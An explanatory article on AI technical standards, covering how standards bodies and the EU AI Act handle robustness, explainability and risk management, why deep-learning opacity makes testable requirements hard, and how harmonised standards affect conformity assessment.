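# Standards for robustness, explainability and risk management in AI, and why deep learning is hard to standardise

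## What a technical standard needs, and what makes a deep-learning model opaque

Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are documents that set out how organisations should build, test, describe and manage AI systems. Many of them, and several of the laws they support, call for systems to be robust, meaning that they keep working when conditions change, and explainable, meaning that people can learn what lay behind an output. They also call for the provider, the organisation that puts a system on the market under its own name, to manage risk by looking for possible harms and reducing them. Most current AI systems use deep learning, a technique in which a computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers until its outputs fit a body of examples. Nobody can read those numbers the way an engineer reads a circuit diagram. This makes deep learning hard to standardise, because a standard needs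 tests that independent parties can repeat and judge.

### Technical standards and the bodies that write them

A technical standard is a document, agreed by consensus among the members of a standards body, that sets requirements, test methods or vocabulary. Following one is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that European drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. Drafters also label each clause as normative, meaning that anyone who claims to follow the standard must respect it, or informative, meaning that it gives background.

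International AI standards come from a committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1, and SC 42 is its subcommittee for AI. According to ISO, SC 42 was created in 2017 and its secretariat is the American standards institute, ANSI. Its work programme runs from basic concepts and data to trustworthiness and applications (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and had 48 more in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

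The European counterpart is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations for general and electrical matters. Portail Qualité counts 18 published documents and 35 in development. JTC 21 can adopt SC 42's standards, but unlike SC 42 it also has the task of supporting European Union law, above all the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems. A provider that follows a European standard cited for this purpose in the EU's Official Journal can claim a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers.

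In the United States, the main author is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance. In China, it is TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, which state agencies direct.

These bodies' documents differ a good deal in what they demand. A terminology standard defines words and sets no requirements that a product could fail. The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), from which later documents borrow many of their definitions. A test-method standard, such as those in the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, describes how to measure something and may leave open what result is good enough. The second part of that series (ISO/IEC, 2023) distinguishes between showing statistically that a system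 maintains its performance under varying conditions and proving that it does.

A management-system standard covers how an organisation works, including who is responsible, which records staff keep and how managers review the work. ISO/IEC 42001 does this for AI, and a separate standard, 42006, covers the bodies that audit and certify companies against it. A certified company could still sell a poor model, because only a product-requirement standard sets out what the product itself must do or withstand. Few of the AI standards on the Luxembourg data sheet are of this second type. The closest are probably European drafts on logging and on cybersecurity, both still in development in July 2026.

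One document can combine several of these functions, which makes it easy to mistake a description of a test for a requirement to pass it. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for drafting normative documents suitable for use for conformity assessment* (2025) therefore starts from the principle that drafters should put requirements for the product, methods such as tests, and rules for the assessment as a whole in separate places. Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets its specified requirements, whether by testing, inspection, audit or certification. Other principles are that a document should be neutral about who carries out the assessment and that results should be comparable.

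### What a testable requirement presupposes

Comparable results depend on a defined property, a method that others can repeat, and a criterion for judging the result. The United States rule for bicycle helmets has all three. It is a federal regulation, not a consensus standard, but it is structured like a product standard that includes its test method.

The property is impact attenuation, or how far a helmet reduces the force on the rider's head when it hits a hard surface. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance* summarises the method. A laboratory takes at least eight helmets of each size and keeps two at room temperature, two at about −15 °C, two at about 50 °C and two under water for between four and 24 hours. It then fixes each helmet to a dummy head containing an instrument that records peak acceleration, and drops it along a guide onto an anvil.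 It must test the heated, chilled and soaked helmets within two minutes of removing them from those conditions. The helmet must hit a flat anvil at about 6.2 metres per second, which takes a fall of about two metres, and a rounded or kerb-shaped anvil at 4.8 metres per second. Four helmets take four blows each, on different spots, and the other four take one each, making 20 impacts for each size.

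The helmet fails if any impact produces a peak acceleration above a single threshold of 300 g, or 300 times the acceleration of gravity. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a failure with any permitted combination of impact site, anvil, order and conditioning counts, and the Commission looks for the "worst case" among them.

Two laboratories applying the rule should agree on whether a helmet passes, because the drafters could list the conditions that matter (hot, cold, wet, flat road, kerb) and because eight samples fairly represent helmets from the same production line. A pass does not mean that the rider will survive a given crash, and the same rule requires manufacturers to print a warning that no helmet can protect against all possible impacts.

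Bisconti and Galisai write that standardisation assumes stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results. AI strains this assumption because many models give different outputs when run repeatedly on the same input. A laboratory can suppress the variation by fixing the random seed (the number that starts the program's random choices), the hardware and the software versions. But a commercial service runs on many machines under changing loads and is updated often, so the laboratory's result may not describe the product customers use. Bisconti and Galisai conclude that a repeatable AI test needs a definition of acceptable variation and a way to measure it.

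### How a neural network is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple operation to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. For two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, the unit computes *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*), where *f* is the simple operation. It then passes the result to the next layer. "Deep" learning uses networks with many layers. The weights and biases are the model's parameters, and training is the search for good values for them.

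Take a network that is to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays:

1. Engineers choose the number and arrangement of units and give the weights random starting values.
2. The training program feeds in X-rays that doctors have already labelled. For an image with the label "pneumonia", the untrained network might output a probability of 0.3.
3. A formula, the loss function, turns the gap between that output and the label into one number, *L*. The larger the error, the larger the loss.
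4. The program works backwards from the output layer and calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This is backpropagation.
5. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, *w* becomes *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* is the size of the step.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 many thousands of times with different examples. The first stage of training a language model works the same way, except that the correct answer is the next piece of a text.

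No one writes down a rule for recognising pneumonia at any stage. This is the difference between what ISO/IEC calls symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols according to explicitly defined rules, and subsymbolic AI, which encodes information implicitly. Suppose a bank's older software contains a line that refuses a loan when repayments would exceed 40 per cent of income. An auditor can find the line, dispute the figure and check that the program applies it. A neural network trained on past loans has no such line. Repayments affect its output through a great many weights, which also carry the influence of income, age and everything else in the application. The auditor could print out every weight and still not know why the network turned down a particular applicant.

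### Three sources of opacity

A model is opaque, or a "black box", if people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot interpret its inner computation as reasons for those outputs. The everyday use of "black box" is broader, so it helps to distinguish, as the sociologist Jenna Burrell did in 2016, between opacity caused by secrecy, by lack of expertise, and by the way machine-learning systems compute.

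Secrecy is the simplest case, in which a company withholds its model, code or training data to protect its business. A court or regulator could in principle order the company to disclose them. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification on explainability, uses the term "closed box" for a system from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs. A model can also be opaque because its audience lacks expertise. A loan officer who cannot read program code will find even the 40 per cent rule obscure, and the remedy is training or a hired expert.

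Neither remedy works on the third source. Some developers publish all the weights of their models, but specialists who study these models still cannot read the weights as rules. ISO/IEC calls such a model an "opaque box", meaning that it does not hold its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form, and notes that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible. A system can also be closed without being opaque, as with a secret points table for scoring borrowers. The specification gives "black box" as an alternative name for both closed and opaque systems, which may be part of why people so often mix debates about disclosure with debates about deep learning.

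In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, the philosophers of science Schuster and Boge (2025) trace the third source to both the size and the form of the computation. Nobody can hold that many parameters in mind and follow how they produce a result. The form would remain a difficulty even in a network small enough to survey, because the weights don't stand for anything before training. In a physicist's model of the solar system, by contrast, a parameter such as the mass of a planet has a meaning before anyone fits it to data. Training gives a network's weights whatever values reduce the loss.

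People may therefore also not know what the network has learned from its data, which Schuster and Boge treat as a separate problem from understanding the model. The X-ray network might respond to diseased tissue, or to a mark that the scanner leaves on images from a hospital with more pneumonia cases. Researchers call a correct answer reached for the wrong reason a "Clever Hans" prediction, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

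This kind of opacity varies in degree, and it may shrink. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to work out what individual parts of a network do. But Bisconti and Galisai write that for many AI systems, nobody can yet offer a mechanistic explanation that engineers would accept as proof of safety.

### Trustworthiness, robustness, explainability and risk

Standards writers use the word "trustworthiness" to cover the properties they want from AI. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way", and its chapter on trustworthiness covers robustness, explainability, reliability, transparency, fairness and several other properties. The definitions of the individual properties are less settled. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page for the committee's planning group, collects definitions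 from the committee's documents, and the same word often has two or three meanings.

Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps its performance when inputs or conditions change. Standard 22989 defines it more ambitiously as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". Nobody could test that, because no laboratory can try every circumstance. The helmet rule works because it names the circumstances that count. According to Schuster and Boge, technical papers typically use a narrower meaning, which is that outputs do not react to specific kinds of change in the input.

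Explainability is how far people can be told, in terms they understand, which factors led to an output. Interpretability is how far they can understand how the model itself works. A bank might be able to tell an applicant that existing debt was the biggest factor in a refusal (some explainability) while its engineers barely understand how the network combines debt with other factors (little interpretability). ISO/IEC uses "explainability" for both, and acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. It also defines the property relative to "a given human audience", so a system can be explainable to its developers but not to the people it affects.

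Standards define risk in two ways. In product-safety standards, it is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. ISO/IEC 22989 instead uses the definition from ISO's general standard on risk management, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the effect can be good or bad and the objectives can be the company's own. The committee's matrix shows that one SC 42 report on trustworthiness defines risk in the general way but then defines safety, in words from the product-safety guide, as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A missed sales target is a risk only under the general definition. The product-safety definition covers an injury to a stranger whether or not avoiding it was among the company's objectives.

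## The argument that opaque models need these three requirements

Engineers usually show that safety-critical software is safe by checking its code against a specification. A learned model has no complete specification and no code that people can read as rules. Evidence about its safety must therefore come from how it behaves when conditions change (robustness), the factors behind its outputs (explainability), and how its provider deals with what remains unknown (risk management). Many AI laws and standards rest on this argument, and critics have disputed several parts of it.

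### Checking software against a specification

A specification sets out what software must do for every input it might receive. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers start from hazards, such as a car following the one in front too closely. They set a safety goal for each hazard and break the goals down into requirements for hardware and software. At each stage they verify that the more detailed design satisfies the one above it, then test the finished parts against the same requirements. They record all this in a safety case, a documented argument that lets an assessor trace the software back to the hazards it should prevent. The standard puts little weight on measuring how often the software fails and instead assumes that sufficiently rigorous development will reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

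In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) went through this process to find where machine learning breaks it. Their main example is a system that recognises pedestrians. People can recognise someone in a wheelchair or behind an umbrella, but nobody can write down a complete set of rules for what a pedestrian looks like, which is a large part of why engineers train such systems on examples. The examples are a poor substitute for a specification, which covers every possible input. A training set is finite and may contain few dangerous situations, because those are rare. Training also doesn't verify the system, since it only fits the model to those examples.

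The other obstacle is that engineers cannot inspect the resulting model's logic. If they could read it, a reviewer could probably spot bad logic in a pedestrian detector even without a specification, because everyone is familiar with pedestrians.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of the standard's toolkit each obstacle removes. For every verification or testing method *m*, they set *C*(*m*) to 1 if engineers could still use it and 0 if not. They gave it a weight *R*(*m*) of 1 if ISO 26262 recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it. The score is the weighted share of methods that survive:

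*S* = Σ *C*(*m*)*R*(*m*) / Σ *R*(*m*)

Averaged over the standard's four safety levels, the results were:

| Situation | Verification methods that remain | Testing methods that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but readable software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but unreadable software | 26% | 97% |

A deep-learning pedestrian detector usually has both problems, and neither row covers that case. But a method that works when both problems are present should also work when only one is, so the shares of usable methods can hardly be higher than 26 and 52 per cent. These figures count methods and do not measure safety, but they suggest why learned models rely so heavily on testing, because unreadable software rules out most verification but almost no testing.

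Aviation has a similar problem. DO-178C, the main guidance on airborne software, calls for engineers to trace every requirement to code and all code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that a neural network can't be traced this way because no requirement determines any particular weight. Quoting an earlier aviation report, it describes the link between requirements and weights as "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also attributes the problem to outputs that vary between runs, but this seems less convincing because a laboratory can suppress the variation and still be unable to trace the results to a requirement.

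*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a literature review, concludes that a specification for machine learning would have to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes a "specification bottleneck" for machines such as cars and robots, whose safety requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and unwritten expectations. The paper proposes having large general-purpose AI models draft requirements, which engineers would check for consistency, compare with data and review. If this works, it will weaken the premise that learned models lack a specification, but it will not make their weights readable.

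### What each requirement adds

Suppose the pneumonia network from the previous section has learned to rely on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. Robustness tests would show how its accuracy changes when a laboratory adds noise, lowers the contrast or brings in images from elsewhere. These tests can give strong evidence without anyone inspecting the model's internals. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical certificate that the probability of failure stays below a chosen limit across a defined range of inputs. The certificate does not cover other inputs, explainability or fairness. If every image in the range carried the scanner's mark, the network could receive the certificate and then fail at another hospital.

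An explanation might have exposed the problem earlier. Some methods highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. If they highlighted a corner of the picture instead of the lungs, engineers would know to test images without the mark. Explainability therefore helps people decide which changes in conditions to test. Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020), in *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the European Commission's science service, call robustness and explainability complementary, partly because understanding a model helps people judge how reliable it is. But an explanation that highlights the lungs does not show how often the network is wrong. It may also misrepresent what the network computed, and Schuster and Boge argue that explanations must pass a kind of robustness test before anyone relies on them.

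Even with good evidence of both kinds, the hospital would still have to work out who could be hurt, how much worse a missed pneumonia is than a false alarm, and whether a radiologist should read every image again. It would also have to plan for failures that nobody thought to test for. Risk management adds these steps, and it covers the people and procedures around the model as well as the model itself. Without evidence about the model, though, a risk assessment would be largely guesswork.

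The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published perhaps the fullest official version of this argument. Its *Concept Paper* of March 2024 begins by noting that existing methods for assuring software development do not fit learning. It proposes "learning assurance", a set of planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model, which should show that the model copes with new data and is robust in foreseeable conditions. It also asks for explanations that give engineers, certifiers and accident investigators detail about how the model works, and give pilots and air traffic controllers relevant information in time to act on it. EASA accepts that people may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet these objectives, so it adds a separate step for reducing the remaining risk.

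EASA did not treat that last step as enough to get every system approved. It grades components by how serious their failure would be, with level A the most serious. At first, it planned to accept models trained on labelled examples only outside the two highest levels, because some methods for showing compliance at those levels did not yet exist. It planned to accept models trained without labels only at level D, which is much less critical. EASA's later proposal 2025-07, for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, responds directly to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, meaning those in uses or products for which the Act requires an assessment before sale.

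Researchers on automated driving have similar concerns. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) finds that models' black-box character, robustness and explainability are recurring themes in the literature on assuring them.

### How the lists developed

Robustness, explainability and risk management come from longer lists of what makes AI trustworthy, which several bodies drew up for different purposes.

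The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. Its seven requirements cover human control over AI, robustness and safety, the handling of personal and other data, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. *Complying with the EU AI Act* (Seifi, Sukianto and colleagues, 2025) describes what each requirement includes. Robustness includes accuracy, resistance to attack and fallback plans. Transparency includes explainability, traceability and clear communication. Risk management is not on the list, although the items on safety and accountability partly overlap with it.

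In 2020 ISO and IEC published TR 24028, a technical report that surveys trustworthiness in AI for standards writers. It discusses explainability as one way to establish trust, describes typical threats and ways to reduce them, and covers properties such as reliability, resilience and safety. It doesn't set levels of trustworthiness that a system must reach. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework followed in 2023 with a list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The list pairs explainability with interpretability, puts transparency under a separate characteristic, and includes robustness under "valid and reliable". The whole framework is meant for managing risk, and it organises that work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

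The AI Act of 2024 turned some of these ideas into legal duties. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the expert group's guidelines as the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness, but the Act rearranges them considerably:

| Document | Legal force | Robustness | Explainability | Risk management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group guidelines (2019) | None | A requirement, joined with safety | Part of transparency | Not a separate item |
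| ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020) | None; a survey | One of many technical topics | A way to establish trust | Covered as threats and mitigations |
| NIST framework (2023) | Voluntary | Part of "valid and reliable" | A characteristic, with interpretability | The purpose of the framework |
| AI Act (2024) | Binding for high-risk systems | Article 15, with accuracy and cybersecurity | Part of transparency, Article 13 | Article 9 |

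Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. It does not require every system to explain each output, and providers' instructions must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable". Article 9 concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a brief from the Commission's science service, points out that existing ISO/IEC work tends to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI. A company could therefore follow an international risk standard carefully and still not address the risks that the Act covers.

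Societal and environmental well-being was on the 2019 list, but the Act has no corresponding requirement for high-risk systems. It encourages providers to adopt further elements of the guidelines voluntarily.

Each of these lists includes items that opacity does not explain. A bank's simple points table for loans could still invade privacy or discriminate, even if anyone could read it. The argument from opacity gives a special reason for only a few of the items, and these were already useful before deep learning. According to the argument, people have to rely on them more when nobody can check the model by reading it.

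### Why careful providers need a signal

There is also an economic case for standards. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not. Buyers will therefore pay only what an average car is worth, so owners of good cars don't sell.

The same could happen with AI systems. Suppose that half the suppliers of a hospital system are careful. Their system costs €80,000 to supply and is worth €100,000 to the hospital. The other half cut corners, and theirs costs €40,000 and is worth €50,000. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, €75,000. Careful suppliers would lose at least €5,000 on every sale, so they withdraw, and the hospital can buy only systems worth €50,000. Yet both sides would have benefited if a careful supplier had sold its system at any price between €80,000 and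 €100,000.

A certificate can bring careful suppliers back if it is much harder for careless suppliers to get. If the hospital pays €100,000 for a certified system, a careful supplier gains if certification costs less than €20,000. A careless supplier earns €10,000 by selling without a certificate and would earn €60,000 with one, minus the cost of passing. So the certificate works only if passing would cost the careless supplier more than €50,000. If the assessment were only paperwork that either supplier could complete for €15,000, both would get certified, and the hospital would again pay for average quality.

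Deep learning fits Akerlof's model with one complication. Akerlof's sellers know the quality of their cars, but the provider of an opaque model may not know its weaknesses either. The provider does know how carefully it chose the data and how much it tested the model, and a buyer can see little of this. Bisconti and Galisai argue that without shared standards, every provider would invent its own proof that a system is adequate, and assessors would struggle to compare the proofs.

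The signal also depends on who does the checking. The AI Act provides for notified bodies, outside organisations that assess some high-risk systems. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) suggests that the public may read a developer's willingness to undergo outside review as a sign of trustworthiness. It also warns that under the Commission's 2021 proposal developers could choose their notified body and pay it a fee, which gives the body a reason to please its customers. In the example, a lenient assessor makes it easier to pass for the suppliers the certificate is supposed to keep out.

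### Using readable models instead

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop trying to explain black-box models used for high-stakes decisions and should instead use models that are interpretable from the start. An explanation simpler than the original model must disagree with it somewhere, because if the two always agreed, the explanation could replace the model. A person affected by a decision cannot tell whether the explanation disagrees with the model in their case.

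Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. A main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that can draw on more than 130 factors and that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin and colleagues found that a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well. Rudin therefore proposes that nobody deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

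The COMPAS case bears only partly on deep learning, since the program is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. It also uses a table of meaningful facts about a person, and simple models tend to do well on that kind of data. For recognising pedestrians or understanding speech, nobody has a short list of rules that matches a deep network, although Rudin's group has built image classifiers that explain their outputs by comparison with stored examples. A readable model can still fail when conditions change. For example, rules fitted to arrests in one county may predict badly in another, so readable models also need robustness tests and risk management.

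Within those limits the objection seems right, and parts of European policy have moved towards it. Hamon and colleagues recommended "explainability-by-design" for systems that might harm people's fundamental rights. EASA reports that high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards AI built from explicit knowledge. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers systems unsuitable for such uses in aviation if nobody can follow their inputs, processing and decisions. EASA would allow some opacity where providers can control the remaining risk. Rudin's milder proposal could fit either approach, and it has the practical advantage that an assessor could check whether a provider had made the comparison.

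### Accepting results without a known mechanism

The philosopher Alex John London makes almost the opposite objection, that explanations get too much weight. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood remains uncertain. Doctors used both drugs because they had evidence that they helped. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. London concludes that regulators should test medical AI rigorously and restrict it to the tasks for which it has proved accurate. Patients could die if regulators demanded less accurate models because people can understand them.

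A well-known pneumonia study supports this view but also raises a difficulty for it. Rich Caruana and colleagues trained models to predict which patients would die, and found that patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, some asthma patients could have died. London replies that the model was accurate about deaths under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision without validating it for that purpose. But the researchers noticed the problem because a rule-based model trained on the same data produced a rule they could read, and more testing on patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern without revealing the problem.

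Drug trials also have an advantage that AI tests often lack, because a lithium tablet is chemically the same in every hospital. A model may be used with new scanners and different patients, and its software may be updated. Schuster and Boge acknowledge the argument that extensive testing makes understanding less important, but reply that it is unclear how to judge when the tests are numerous and varied enough.

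London wants tests on varied data, a search for the conditions in which accuracy breaks down, and checks after deployment, all of which amount to robustness and risk management. The disagreement is therefore only over whether explainability should be compulsory. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, takes a middle position. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. The requirement would then depend on how much a system decides on its own, which is probably a better rule than requiring explainability of every system.

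### Public trust and acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues object instead to the use of the word "trustworthy". The Commission wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it more. Its 2021 proposal treated trustworthiness largely as a matter of whether a system's risks were acceptable. It banned uses with unacceptable risks and required any remaining risk in a high-risk system to be acceptable. Laux and colleagues argue that acceptability is a value judgement. Under the proposal, developers would often make that judgement, although the people exposed to the risk might disagree.

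Some assessment schemes take the same step openly. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, tells assessors to consider an application trustworthy if the remaining risks are negligible in every area that needs medium or high protection.

Public trust also depends on other things, and researchers know little about them. Laux and colleagues searched for work on trust in AI in the public sector and found 541 papers, but only nine were empirical studies that fitted their question, and none of those had participants from the EU. In one of the nine, a Japanese study of care plans for older people, respondents were more likely to trust a plan prepared with AI when told that a human remained involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues point out that such an assurance might raise trust even if the human had almost no influence on the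 result.

One possible reply is that most people have to rely on shortcuts anyway. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the Act as a system for producing "proxies of trustworthiness". The CE marking lets people rely on a high-risk system without assessing the model themselves, much as they do with other products, and public authorities oversee the marking. This is a reasonable defence of having a label, but it does not settle who should decide which risks are acceptable. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), which favours a standard of reasonableness, concedes that such decisions will further trustworthiness only if the people who make them have legitimacy.

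The complaint about engineering trust may apply less to the final Act, which, according to *Beyond trustworthy AI*, promotes trustworthy AI without setting an explicit goal for human trust. Article 9 still requires the remaining risk to be one that the provider judges acceptable. Robustness tests and explanations can inform that judgement, for instance by showing how often the pneumonia network misses a case and on which kinds of image, but they cannot determine how many missed cases patients should have to accept.

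## How a European standard becomes a condition of market entry

Like Article 9, Article 15 of the AI Act leaves much for the provider to decide. It requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no figure or test. Technical standards are supposed to fill in these details. Providers may ignore the standards, but they must then justify their own choices, and some also need an outside assessment that they could otherwise have avoided.

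The scheme comes from product safety law. For toys, lifts and machinery, EU legislators have long set broad "essential requirements" and left the technical solutions to standards bodies. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* contrasts this scheme with the EU's earlier digital laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation.

### From the Act to a product on sale

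The procedure for a high-risk AI system runs as follows:

1. The European Parliament and the Council set essential requirements for the system in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. Article 17 adds a duty for the provider to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for developing, testing and monitoring its products.
2. The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which lists the standards it wants and sets a deadline. The two bodies may decline it.
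3. Experts write the drafts in JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards. Commission officials attend as observers and do not draft.
4. CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry. National standards bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it.
5. The committee revises the draft, and the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote.
6. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. Their members, in 34 countries, must adopt it as a national standard without changing it.
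7. The Commission assesses whether the standard satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover.
8. If so, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then becomes a harmonised standard that gives a presumption of conformity.
9. The provider completes a conformity assessment, signs a declaration that the system complies, attaches the CE marking and, for most high-risk uses, registers the system in an EU database. It may then sell the system.

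A standard can therefore be finished and on sale for months before it has any special legal effect. Even after citation, the presumption of conformity applies only to the legal provisions that the standard covers. Each harmonised standard has an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that matches its clauses to articles of the law. For example, a provider that follows a standard on logging gains no presumption that its system meets the accuracy requirements.

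The Commission made its first AI standardisation request, M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. It later replaced M/593 with a second request, M/613, to match the Act's final text. The second request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten topics, including risk management, robustness and transparency, but explainability is not a separate topic.

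The preamble to the second request calls harmonised standards "technology-neutral and performance-based", which would suit a rule like the one for bicycle helmets. The annex also allows specifications based on technology, process or methodology. "Where applicable", standards must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". So the Commission wanted tests that an outsider could judge, but it didn't insist on them for every topic. It also set no performance levels itself. The legislators had left that task to the Commission, which passed it on to JTC 21.

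The request allows JTC 21 to build on existing international standards only if they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. The European Commission's *General FAQ* cites ISO/IEC 42001 as one that does not fit, because its goals and definitions differ from those of the Act's quality management system. A company with a 42001 certificate may find much of its paperwork useful, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity with the Act.

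### What the presumption changes

The European Commission explains the presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of proof, so that public authorities have to disprove conformity.

The Act treats scoring loan applicants as a high-risk use of AI. Suppose a company sells software for this purpose, and a cited standard sets out how to measure the software's accuracy and which results to report. If the company follows the standard, an authority that doubts the software must show that the software still falls short of the law. Without the standard, the company must describe its own solution in detail in the technical documentation and be ready to convince the authority that the solution meets Article 15. It might use an international standard or published research as evidence, but neither would shift the burden of proof.

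Under EU product law, this second path is supposed to be workable. The essential requirements are meant to be precise enough to bind manufacturers by themselves, so that someone can check a product against them without a standard. This works fairly well for a toy with small parts, because the manufacturer can design its own test to show that a child can't swallow them. The loan company would first have to establish what level of accuracy is "appropriate", and then show that its test measures accuracy among the people who will actually apply for loans. Researchers have no agreed method for much of this. A presumption of conformity is therefore probably worth more to a provider of deep-learning systems than to a toy manufacturer.

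A provider that breaches its duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a cautious company will follow a cited standard even if it thinks its own method is better. Customers and assessors are likely to judge providers by the same standard, which further discourages the use of alternatives.

But the presumption of conformity is mainly a legal one. Authorities can still challenge a system that follows every clause, and citing a standard does not make a disputed test in it more accurate. A provider that passes a weak test in a standard gets the same legal protection as it would from passing a good one.

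### When a notified body must take part

Article 43 of the Act sets out the routes for conformity assessment, which depend on what a system is for and hardly at all on how it works. For example, a deep network and a simple interpretable model that score the same loan applicants take the same route.

For the loan software, that route is internal control, in which the provider assesses itself. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the essential requirements. It also confirms that its development process and its plans for monitoring the product match that documentation. Most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, education and credit, follow this route. The provider needs no notified body, whether or not it has applied a standard.

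Different rules apply to biometric systems, which include software that identifies people in a crowd from their faces and systems that infer people's emotions. The provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute rules, where it has issued them. If neither exists, or the provider has applied a standard only in part, a notified body must examine both the quality management system and the technical documentation. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority carries out this examination instead.

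A biometric system needs outside assessment unless its provider follows the standard. The reasoning is that a detailed standard leaves the provider less to decide, but this depends on how specific the standard is. A standard that mainly requires the provider to choose a suitable test and record the result would remove the outside assessor while leaving the provider most of its discretion.

Under this route, notified bodies can examine the training and test data, ask for more evidence and run their own tests. If other reasonable checks have failed, they can also obtain access to the trained model and its parameters. They will probably learn more about a deep network from new tests than from this access. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years before renewal, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that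 the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not require a new assessment.

A third route applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The pneumonia network from the earlier sections would be a medical device, so its provider would follow the medical device procedure, with the AI requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following all the relevant harmonised standards. For a high-risk AI product, Article 43 allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or substitute rules that cover all the AI requirements. A product could therefore need assessment by a notified body because one AI standard is missing, even if the manufacturer has followed every standard for the product itself.

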